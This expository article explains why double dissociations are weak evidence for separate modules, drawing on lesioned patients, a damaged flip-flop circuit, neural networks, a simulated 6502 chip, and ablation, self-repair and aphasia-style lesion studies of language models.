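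Whether a gap between a person's scores on two tasks is unusual depends on how closely the tasks are related. Suppose scores on both tasks follow a normal distribution and are measured in standard deviations from the average. If their correlation is r, the gap has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2r). For unrelated tasks this is 1.41, and about 48% of people will have a gap of at least one. For a correlation of 0.84 it is 0.57, and only about 8% of people will have a gap that large.

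Researchers had reported some patients who were much better with nouns than verbs, and some with the reverse pattern. In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) studied 157 patients at a hospital in Rome who had been tested for suspected language problems, and found a correlation of 0.84 between naming objects and naming actions. They first used a strict definition of a dissociation, one standard deviation above average on one task and one below on the other. About nine patients would have met it if the tasks had been unrelated, but none did. They then drew a boundary that, given the correlation, should contain 90% of patients. Ten patients fell outside it, three relatively better with nouns and seven with verbs.

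The second method finds unusual patients whom the first one misses. But it is meant to put about a tenth of patients outside the boundary whatever the tasks are, so finding ten is not alone evidence that nouns and verbs depend on separate components. Simpler counts can be misleading too. Bates and colleagues also studied patients at risk of neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space. Scores on two tests for neglect had a correlation of 0.60, yet 39 of 146 patients were above average on one and below average on the other. Only 20 of the 157 language patients showed this pattern for nouns and verbs. By this count, two tests of the same disorder dissociated more often than two tasks that were supposed to dissociate.

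Researchers can also miss real dissociations. A seminar abstract in World Wide's *Statistical Power* notes that comparisons between one patient and a group of healthy people have an upper limit on their power to detect a deficit. Testing more healthy people doesn't remove this limit, because there is still only one patient. Suppose a condition lowers scores by two standard deviations on average, and people with the condition vary as much as healthy people do. A test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people will then detect the deficit at most about 64% of the time. Failing to find a dissociation in one patient is therefore weak evidence that two tasks share all their components.

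## Damage experiments on systems whose design is known

Neuropsychologists can't check an inferred diagram against the brain's real design, because nobody knows that design in enough detail. Engineers know how their own circuits work, and researchers can inspect every connection in an artificial neural network. Several groups have therefore damaged such systems and compared their real parts with the parts a double dissociation would suggest.

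### A memory circuit with seven gates

Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, chose a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit in a computer's memory. Its input is a stream of "a"s and "b"s. It performs two tasks, and a control signal switches it between them. In the first, it repeats each letter as it arrives. In the second, it holds the letter it received at a certain moment and ignores later ones.

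The circuit has two AND gates, two OR gates and three NOT gates. Write "a" as 0 and "b" as 1. Let x be the input and c the control signal, which is 1 for repeating and 0 for holding. The gates compute

S = x AND c

R = (NOT x) AND c

P = NOT (S OR Q)

Q = NOT (R OR P),

where Q is the output. S sets the output to "b", and R resets it to "a". During holding, c is 0, so S and R are both 0 whatever the input is. That leaves P = NOT Q and Q = NOT P, a loop in which either letter keeps itself in place.

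Chater and Ganis cut each wire in turn, which they treated as sending a 0 to the gate at its end. They also damaged each AND and OR gate in four ways, so that it always gave 0, always gave 1, or passed on only one of its two inputs. A damaged NOT gate passed on its input unchanged. Five of these lesions removed repetition and spared holding, nine removed holding and spared repetition, and 16 removed both. (The double losses they go on to describe add up to only 13, but their argument doesn't depend on the total.)

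If a cut removes the feedback link from Q to P, P depends only on S, so P = NOT S. The circuit still repeats both letters perfectly. To repeat a "b", it has S = 1 and R = 0, which makes P = 0 and Q = 1. To repeat an "a", it has S = 0 and R = 1, which makes Q = 0. But during holding S is 0, so P is 1 and Q is 0, and the circuit produces "a" whatever it was supposed to hold.

Another lesion fixes R at 0. When a "b" arrives, S = 1 makes P = 0 and Q = 1, as it should. When an "a" follows, S returns to 0, but Q is still 1, which keeps P at 0 and therefore Q at 1, so the output stays at "b" from then on. Holding is unaffected because R would be 0 during holding anyway.

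| Circuit | Output when repeating a, b, a, b | Output when holding "b" | Output when holding "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | a, b, a, b | b | a |
| Feedback link cut | a, b, a, b | a | a |
| R fixed at 0 | a, b, b, b | b | a, if the circuit starts at "a" |

These two lesions form a clear double dissociation. The obvious diagram has a decision box that sends the input to either a repetition module or a holding module, much like the two routes in the dual-route model of reading. Damage to either module would remove one task, and damage to the decision box would remove both. The diagram could also explain why a damaged circuit often gets stuck on one letter, if each module had one component for "a" and another for "b".

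None of these modules exists. If the circuit has any larger parts, they are a group of gates that admits or blocks the input and another group that stores the latest letter. Both tasks require both groups. Chater and Ganis point out that a neuropsychologist would probably reject this description, because damage to either group ought to impair both tasks. The double dissociation therefore suggests a false decomposition and is evidence against the most accurate one.

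### Why the flip-flop misleads

Two equally severe faults in a single logic gate can produce both halves of the double dissociation. The gate that computes R should output 1 for only one of its four input combinations. If it always outputs 0, it is wrong for that one combination, and the circuit can no longer repeat. If it outputs NOT x and ignores the control signal, it is also wrong for only one combination, but the circuit repeats correctly and cannot hold a "b", because the next "a" resets it. The standard inference does not fit these faults because it treats damage as a loss of capacity, where an injury leaves a module with less of some resource.

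A defender of the inference could make the weaker claim that each task needs at least one thing the other doesn't. The feedback link fits this claim, since only holding depends on it. The reset signal fits it less well. With R fixed at 0, the circuit passes the holding test only if it starts each trial at "a", because once it has stored a "b", it can't take in an "a". So whether this lesion counts as sparing holding depends on how the experimenter runs the trials.

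The specific errors are more informative than the double dissociation. One lesion made the circuit give "b" for every "a" and "a" for every "b" when repeating, and alternate endlessly between the two when holding. Chater and Ganis note that none of their modular diagrams explains this, but the circuit's equations do. If the last NOT gate passes on its input unchanged, then Q = R OR P. An input of "a" makes R equal to 1 and the output "b", while an input of "b" makes R and P both 0 and the output "a". During holding, P = NOT Q and Q = P, so the output flips at every step. A researcher who had already thought of the right circuit could have used these errors to confirm it, but the counts of lost and spared tasks would not have suggested that circuit.

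### Trained networks with and without spare units

An engineer laid out the flip-flop by hand, and every gate matters. A trained neural network may spread its computation over many units. In 1988 Shallice saw no sign that two lesions in a properly distributed network could produce a strong double dissociation. Some early simulations had produced something similar, but only in tiny networks.

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks on a rule with exceptions. In their main example, the network received eight binary digits and normally had to copy them. If the first four digits were all 1s or all 0s, it had to reverse the last three, so 10110010 stayed the same but 11110010 became 11110101. That gave 224 regular patterns and 32 exceptions. The network had 16 hidden units, which are the units between input and output, about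 twice as many as it needed. These were among the strongest dissociations they found in it:

| Damage | Errors on regular patterns | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling all weights by the same factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Adding noise to all weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

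The two hidden units form a weak double dissociation. Bullinaria and Chater concluded that a few units happened to have a large influence on the output without performing any identifiable function on their own, although it would be natural to call one of these two the unit for exceptions and the other the unit for the rule.

Even untrained networks with random weights showed dissociations more often than the usual statistical test predicts. Of 10,000 such networks, 85 had a difference between regular and exceptional patterns that should occur by chance less than once in 10,000 cases. The test assumes that errors are independent, but the exceptions share their first four digits, so one bad weight can probably cause errors on many of them at once. With a different task, Bullinaria and Chater found far fewer dissociations than the test predicts.

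Removing one hidden unit is more likely to change the output of a small network than of a large one. An output unit adds up contributions from the hidden units and gives 1 if the total is well above zero. If the contributions are 9, −7 and 1, the total is 3, and removing the first leaves −6, which flips the output. If the same total comes from 30 contributions of 0.1, removing any one of them leaves 2.9. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units and found that many single contributions were larger than the total in the smaller network, but very few were in the larger one. To avoid misleading results, a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the smallest number of hidden units that can do the task.

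In sufficiently large networks, the double dissociations disappeared. In networks of that size, removing random units or connections has much the same effect as shrinking every total by the same proportion. The first answers to fail are those whose totals were closest to the threshold, usually the answers to irregular items, which the network learned last and least firmly. Bullinaria found the same order of loss whether the damage removed units, removed connections, shrank all the weights or added noise to them. Regular items outlasted irregular ones of the same frequency, so there was only a single dissociation.

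Bullinaria later obtained a full crossover in a large network with no separate modules. During training, irregular items had to appear about 30 times as often as regular ones to make up for their irregularity. The network then lost mostly regular items after light damage and mostly irregular ones after heavy damage. The crossover also required comparing carefully chosen amounts of two kinds of damage, removing units and removing connections. The frequency imbalance has some basis in real languages, where irregular words tend to be common because rare ones drop out of use or become regular.

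Random damage to a large network can also fail to reveal parts that are really there. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units in which 100 do long multiplication, another 100 do long division, and both tasks use the rest. If damage removes 20 units at random, the chance that it misses all the multiplication units is only about 0.3%. A researcher could damage hundreds of copies without seeing division fail while multiplication survived. In brains, neurons with similar functions often lie close together, so a stroke is much more likely than random damage to hit one group and miss another. The absence of double dissociations in large artificial networks therefore doesn't tell us how often modules would produce them in patients.

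### Concrete and abstract words

Patients with deep dyslexia make errors of meaning when they read aloud, such as saying "tree" for "forest". Most of them read concrete words better than abstract ones. Patient PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words. Another patient, CAV, showed the opposite pattern, reading 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words. These opposite patterns suggest that separate systems handle the two kinds of word.

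David Plaut showed in 1995 that damage to a network without such systems could produce both patterns. Plaut and Shallice (1991) describe an early version of the network in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*. It learned 20 concrete and 20 abstract words in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". It turned a word's spelling into semantic features, which are simple elements of meaning like "found in woods", and then turned those features into a pronunciation. Concrete words averaged 18.2 features, and abstract words averaged 4.7. A group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the units for meaning and pulled a rough pattern towards the nearest learned meaning.

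Damage to the connections leading from spelling mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the connections with the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. Bullinaria explains the difference by the number of features each kind of word has. The clean-up units can restore a concrete word's rich pattern of features from an imperfect start, so concrete words rely on them more. Abstract words have fewer features for these units to use, so they depend more on the direct connections from spelling.

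Plaut called this a double dissociation without modularity, while Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly about what to call a module. The two sets of connections are real parts. One helps map spelling to meaning, and the other helps stabilise meanings. But the network uses both for every word, as in Glymour's example of two components that serve both tasks, so neither part is specific to one kind of word.

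Some of Plaut's results are harder to reconcile with the standard inference. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) report in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that random damage at either site in Plaut's network could occasionally produce either deficit. They looked for the same effect in a simpler network with two groups of units, one for spelling and one for meaning. After training ten networks on 80 words, they made ten copies of each and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage between spelling and meaning usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies had more trouble with concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always impaired concrete words more.

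Malharin and colleagues measured error as the distance between the pattern the network produced and the correct one, which makes the two kinds of word hard to compare. If damage turned off every semantic feature, a word with 18 features would be √18 ≈ 4.2 from its correct pattern, and a word with five features only √5 ≈ 2.2, although the network would have lost both meanings completely. The measure may account for some of the greater impairment for concrete words, but it can't explain why copies with the same kind of damage differed in which words were more impaired.

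*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a single-route network as the tails of a bell curve. As with Plunkett and Bandelow's damaged copies, these extremes can look like two opposite disorders if a researcher reports nothing else.

*Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?* (Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut, 2011) recommends testing a series of patients from each of two groups on the same tasks, to check whether the difference between the groups is larger than the variation within them. In a network like Plaut's, this comparison would show the typical effect of damage at each site and make exceptional copies less misleading, but researchers would still have to work out what each site does.

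### Video games on a damaged chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a much larger designed system, using a detailed simulation of the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this processor, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. The simulated chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as three kinds of behaviour. They damaged its 3,510 transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and they counted a game as lost if the system failed to draw the game's first frame.

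| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game. Each one helps with some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits. Yet the damage results could lead a researcher to give the 186 transistors in the second row names like "the Donkey Kong transistor". A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs would form a double dissociation as clean as any in neuropsychology, because disabling either one would stop one game completely while the other still started normally.

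A small operation can look specific to a game because of what the test includes. Suppose a faulty transistor spoils additions only when a certain digit carries over, and only Donkey Kong performs such an addition before its first frame. The fault will stop only Donkey Kong in the test, but it might also stop a fourth game, or Space Invaders a minute into play. Jonas and Kording say the finding is unlikely to generalise to other games. The transistor is needed for Donkey Kong over the range they tested, but that is a poor definition of its function.

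Recording from the transistors didn't correct the mistake. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as a visual neuron might respond to light. Jonas and Kording knew from the design that the five examples they showed were not directly involved in setting that brightness. The match probably came from differences between stages of the game.

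### Is a chip a fair test?

Brains differ from this processor in ways that affect the argument. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and receive far more inputs than a transistor. Brains have spare capacity and can reorganise after an injury, whereas nearly half of the chip's transistors were essential to all three games. Brains also evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. Jonas and Kording accept these differences and advise caution about generalising from processors to brains.

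Jonas and Kording also argue that many of the differences between the chip and brains should make the chip easier to understand. It is small, it has one type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can damage any part of it precisely. Brains also contain components that can change which inputs they receive and where they send their outputs. Jonas and Kording therefore see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

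A more serious difference between the processor and a brain is that the processor is a general-purpose machine, and the program in the game cartridge makes Donkey Kong different from Pitfall. The researchers damaged the processor and left the programs alone, so they could not have found a component for a particular game there. A person's ability to read presumably depends on lasting changes in the brain itself, which an injury can destroy. The flip-flop example avoids this problem because a flip-flop has only its wiring to damage, and the standard inference still gave the wrong answer.

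Trained networks are closer to brains in this respect, because learning stores their abilities in their connections. They may also have spare units, which prevent some of the accidental results that damage produces in small circuits. But Bullinaria and Chater warn that artificial networks may lack structure that brains have from birth and do not learn in biologically realistic ways. Like Davies, they treat a double dissociation as useful evidence with no special status, and they conclude that researchers have to test each non-modular theory by damaging a working model of it.

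### What a better analysis would need

Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have been much more informative if they had also controlled the exact instructions the processor carried out. A game uses most of the processor's abilities within a fraction of a second, so it is hard to tell from a game's failure which ability was lost. If the processor only added pairs of numbers, damage that changed the answers would help identify the circuits involved in addition.

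The errors could then identify parts within those circuits. In binary arithmetic, the digits of a number stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If a fault holds the third digit of the result at one value, each answer will be either correct or wrong by 4. A fault that stops a carry from reaching the next digit will cause errors only for pairs of numbers that need that carry. Someone who suspected that the chip contained an adder could predict these errors, then repeat the test with different numbers and programs.

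This requires some idea of what to look for. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. They also suggest methods for finding small parts within larger ones or comparing several processors. Damaging larger pieces, such as the entire graphics chip, might show roughly where different functions are located, but they don't count that as understanding because it doesn't show how each piece turns its inputs into outputs.

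## Removing components from trained neural networks

Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor by forcing it to stay on. A component of a trained network has no such obvious broken state. It passes on numbers that can take many values, and later layers compute with whatever numbers they receive. To remove a component, a researcher has to choose what to put in its place. Most studies make one of three choices:

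- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value the component takes on another input, usually one chosen at random.

Suppose a component outputs 11 when a sentence is a question and 9 when it isn't, and a later component subtracts 10 and uses the sign of the result. Zero ablation changes that result to −10, although it is normally only 1 or −1. Mean ablation changes it to 0, which removes the information with a smaller jump, but the network never normally produces that value either. Resampling gives 1 or −1, which are both normal values, but half of the replacements will match the correct value by chance, so the results have to be averaged over many replacements. Resampling can also make this component indicate a statement while others still indicate a question, a combination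 the network may never have produced before.

A replacement value can also be too similar to the original. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a model must track whether a variable in a program holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name. Replacing each component's value with its value on the paired prompt therefore has no effect on the components that copy the name, so they look irrelevant even though the task depends on them.

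Researchers also choose how much to remove. Removing one component and keeping the rest tests whether that component is necessary for the behaviour. Keeping a proposed circuit and removing everything else tests whether the circuit is sufficient. A component can pass either test and fail the other. A teapot plate needs its power cord, but the cord can't warm the tea by itself. If a plate had two heating wires that could each keep the tea warm, either would be sufficient and neither would be necessary. The results also depend on the replacement values, especially in a test of sufficiency, which replaces almost every value in the network at once.

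### When removing a part changes little

The layers of a transformer add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. The model uses the final total to compute a score, or logit, for each possible next token. There are two natural ways to measure how much a component matters. Its direct effect is the amount its output adds to a given token's logit. Its ablation effect is the amount that logit falls when the component is removed. One would expect the ablation effect to be at least as large, because removing a component also removes input that later components may use.

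In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They found that when they removed a layer, later layers partly compensated for the loss in most cases. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, normally lowered the favoured token's score, and they lowered it less after the removal. This compensation was surprising because the model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and so might encourage a network to develop backups.

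Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair when they removed single attention heads from several families of models processing ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

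Perhaps 30% of this repair involved no response from any other head or neuron. Before it computes the logits, the model divides the residual stream by S, a measure of the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If D is the change in the head's direct effect, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × D.

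If a logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling alone restores 0.19 of the missing 0.5. With a logit of 30, the change is 0.6 − 0.51 = 0.09, so the logit rises. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises after zero ablation of a head in a model's last layer, where no later component could have responded.

### Spare parts and brakes

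Two kinds of component could account for the rest of the repair. A backup does little until the main part fails and then takes over its job. A brake always opposes the main part, and this opposition disappears when the main part is removed. Suppose a main part adds 5 to a logit and a brake subtracts 40% of whatever the main part adds. Together they contribute 3. Removing the main part then lowers the logit by 3 instead of 5, although no other component has taken over its job.

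The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". Earlier work had identified three attention heads that write the correct name to the output and eight that back them up. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads. The correct name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they repeated the ablation with the backups held at their normal outputs, the lead fell by about another 0.57. Ablation alone would make the three main heads seem to provide only 11% of the lead.

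Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in an intact network can fail to identify a backup. For example, one component might output 1 if the main part's output falls below some level and 0 otherwise, while another always outputs 0. While the main part works, both output 0 and removing either makes no difference, so they can be told apart only once the main part is gone.

The proposed method measures the effect of removing each head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them absent, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other groups of three heads instead, which did similar damage, lowered the figure to about 40%, so the growth depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage their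 removal does.

The method worked less well where nobody had already documented the backups. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads whose effect grew more also tended to do more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. To use the method, a researcher must also already know the main part.

To tell a backup from a brake, one can turn the main part down gradually. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, did this in four models that judge whether statements are true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal value for a statement, which they call a dose of 1, to the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, a dose of −1. At each dose λ they measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches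 on when the signal fails should give a flat line and then a sudden rise. Most components instead followed a sloping straight line,

E(λ) = a + gλ,

with a and g fixed for each component and type of statement. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those sloped downwards, as a brake's line does. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the response to two others fairly well, although the researchers acknowledge that another smooth curve might do so too. They had selected components whose weights were linked to words about truth, so the high share of counterweights may not hold elsewhere.

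Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name task responded in the same way, and they conclude that the task's backup heads were never really on standby. Gong's results partly support this, since the backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model and responded more as more of the main heads were removed. A component can help produce the answer and still be a counterweight in this sense, as long as it helps less when the main part does more.

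Self-repair may not always work this way. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten information-retrieving heads, one at a time, from another model, Pythia-410M. The backups' net response increased, while heads that suppress copying gradually stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so these backups must have been reacting to something besides the direct loss of that signal.

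Ahmad's doses also make it easier to see what an ordinary ablation does. If a neuron has the value a on a statement and a′ on the matching one, and m is halfway between them, then replacing its value with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′).

Suppose the neuron is at 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. Setting it to 2 gives a dose of 0, which removes the difference between them. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, so zero ablation replaces the signal for "true" with a signal for "false" that is stronger than the one the false statement produces. Mean ablation can overshoot as well. If the average over all statements is 2 and a pair has the values 2.4 and 2.2, mean ablation gives a dose of −3.

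A null result is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a component does a certain job. If it does, there is a 50% chance that self-repair will hide its removal, and if it doesn't, removing it will have no visible effect 95% of the time. Finding no effect then lowers the probability that the component does the job only from 50% to about 34%. A component may also matter only on inputs that nobody tested, like some of the attention heads in Li's bracket networks. The problem may get worse as models improve. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) traces redundancy to layered structure in the training data and argues that larger models and more complex reasoning will reinforce it.

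### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the parts of a network easier to separate by changing how they trained it. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron could interact with only a few others. They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark.

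For each task, an automatic search looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task when every other node was held at its average value. A node is a small unit, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. The resulting circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those the same search found in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. This search tested whether the circuit's nodes were sufficient for the task. To test whether they were necessary, Gao and colleagues held only those nodes at their averages and left the rest of the network alone, which made performance much worse.

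The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value. That value determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

Another circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list averages 2/10 = 0.2 and a simple list averages 1/10 = 0.1, so the circuit gets both right. But the average falls as a list grows. After 40 tokens, the nested list averages only 2/40 = 0.05, so the circuit should wrongly predict one bracket.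 It should also wrongly predict two brackets for a simple list if a comment before the list contains an extra opening bracket.

Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions. The unablated model failed on long nested lists, and its failures followed the size of the average. This is much better evidence for the averaging mechanism than the ablations are, because the search had not used those long lists and the failure occurred in the complete network. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they take an average too, though they might lose track of brackets for some other reason.

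The bracket circuit is more connected to the rest of the network than its diagram suggests. Its six channels have 283 connections to other parts of the network, but the diagram uses four connections. To simplify the circuit, the researchers removed some apparently redundant components by hand, such as a later attention layer that repeated and amplified the count, and scaled up others to compensate. They warn that this rescaling can hide other uses of the same nodes, although they found that replacing the later layer's signal with a multiple of the earlier layer's signal did little harm.

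A circuit found on one task may also have other functions elsewhere. A follow-up presented at a 2026 conference, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, therefore tested individual weights on the full range of training text. A language model wrote a short description of when each weight matters, and the researchers checked the description on new text. By this test, 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models were interpretable, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones. Most weights failed even in the sparse models, which also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability.

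Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation doesn't prove that a circuit is faithful. They describe a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with its value on other inputs and swaps any values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Their circuits didn't fully pass this test. Gao and colleagues still thought mean ablation was unlikely to make a circuit look better than it was, because putting a network into an unusual state should harm it much more often than help it.

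### Circuits that the search creates

That argument would be convincing if someone chose the nodes to remove before seeing the results. But the search tries many combinations and keeps the ones that work, so it can find the rare cases where an unusual state helps.

A researcher who repeated the work in 2026, using simple stories instead of code, again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, but also showed that the search can find a small circuit for something the network doesn't do. One task was to complete sentences such as "when Rita went out" with "he" or "she". The researcher replaced the correct answers with nonsense, so that the target was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about ten nodes, so it was harder to find a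 circuit for the nonsense, but 30 nodes is still small.

Cancellation can explain how such a circuit arises. Suppose one component adds 4 to the score for "is" after a male name and subtracts 4 after a female name, while another does the opposite. In the whole network they cancel, so the name's gender has no effect on the choice. If the search removes one, the network starts to answer "is" or "when" according to gender. Real components rarely cancel so neatly, but the search has many combinations to choose from, since there are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to pick 30 nodes from 1,000.

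Even the circuits for sensible tasks sometimes worked differently from the original network. One node responded to male names in the original network but to female names in the pruned one. Another appeared to identify the gender of the first person in a sentence, but in the original network its activity at the end of the sentence did not depend on that person. An attention head attended strongly to the name in the original network but equally to every word in the pruned one. The pruned circuit could work without focusing on the name because it had kept only nodes that were barely active on other words.

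The clearest failure involved sentences with two people, in which the final pronoun, "him" or "her", had to match the first person's gender. In every sentence used for the search, one person was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. These rules give different answers on sentences about two men or two women. The whole network was right on 81% of those sentences, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the circuits that did well in the search were wrong on almost all of them. Changing only the random starting point of the search could change which rule a circuit followed.

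The network's normalisation step can also let the search find circuits that don't work the way the original network does. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the final division enlarges whatever is left, and a few nodes can do what originally took many. When the researcher kept the divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. Keeping the divisors fixed improved one network's circuits on same-gender sentences but made another's worse, so it isn't a complete solution.

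These results don't show how many of Gao's circuits are misleading. The replication used zero ablation because it usually produced smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. The researcher thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The results also don't undermine the evidence that the bracket model takes an average, because that evidence comes from the behaviour of the whole network.

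A better test would remove different subsets of the outside nodes instead of removing them all together. If those nodes are irrelevant, the circuit should work with any of them present or absent. Researchers who divide up networks by their weights have suggested removing random subsets, or searching for the subset whose removal does the most harm. In the cancellation example, random removal would restore the missing component about half the time, and the nonsense answers would disappear. The search for the most harmful subset needs limits, because it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting small accidental effects on each input. One suggestion is to require the same removals for a whole batch of inputs.

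### Giving language models aphasia tests

Aphasia is a loss of language ability caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia typically speak slowly in short, ungrammatical phrases but understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense, and have trouble understanding others. In 2026, three groups damaged language models and compared the results with these conditions.

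In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (January 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small subnetworks and uses only some of them for each token. They trained copies of both models on transcripts from patients with each type of aphasia and noted which components contributed most to the training. They then damaged those components in the original models, up to 2% of the total (about 20 of 1,024 experts in the mixture-of-experts model), by overwriting their weights with random numbers.

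Wang and colleagues measured the damage with a clinical test, the Western Aphasia Battery, using only the questions a model can answer in text. The test is scored out of 100, and patients who score below 93.8 count as having aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so even slight damage could put them below that cutoff. Damaging the selected components lowered the scores more than damaging the same number of random ones. In the dense model, the effects of Broca and Wernicke damage became more similar as the damage became more severe. In the mixture-of-experts model, Wernicke damage lowered the score faster than Broca damage, which they take as a sign that the model's parts are more separate.

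The overall score measures only severity, so it cannot show that the two kinds of damage caused different kinds of aphasia. A classifier recognised the intended type in 80–95% of texts from the models trained on patients' speech, but none of those texts came from the damaged models. The evidence that the damaged models produced distinct types is mostly a few examples, such as answering "How are you today?" with just "Yes".

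Roll, Kries and colleagues ran a broader study, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (May 2026), on five models with about a billion parameters each. In each test, they picked one layer and one of seven kinds of weight matrix, and set between a quarter and all of that matrix's weights to zero. Another language model checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms from the Text Aphasia Battery, a test designed for written text. It also checked 6,000 transcripts of human speech, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

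The models' symptoms depended on what the researchers had damaged. Damage to feed-forward layers led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while damage to attention affected fluency and the sounds of words relatively more. The differences were reliable but small. About 59% of outputs had at least one symptom after feed-forward damage, and about 57% after attention damage. Grammar and meaning suffered most from damage to early layers, while problems with fluency and word sounds peaked around 60% of the way through. The symptoms were much less like those of patients than the January study would suggest:

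| Symptom | Human transcripts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic speech | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The models always output the most likely next token, which encourages loops, so this table probably exaggerates the last difference. But the symptoms also occurred in different combinations in the models than in people. In a smaller sample that speech and language specialists checked, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a rule for the classical syndromes, and none of the 255 model texts did. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing a component from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, as one would expect if larger models have more redundancy.

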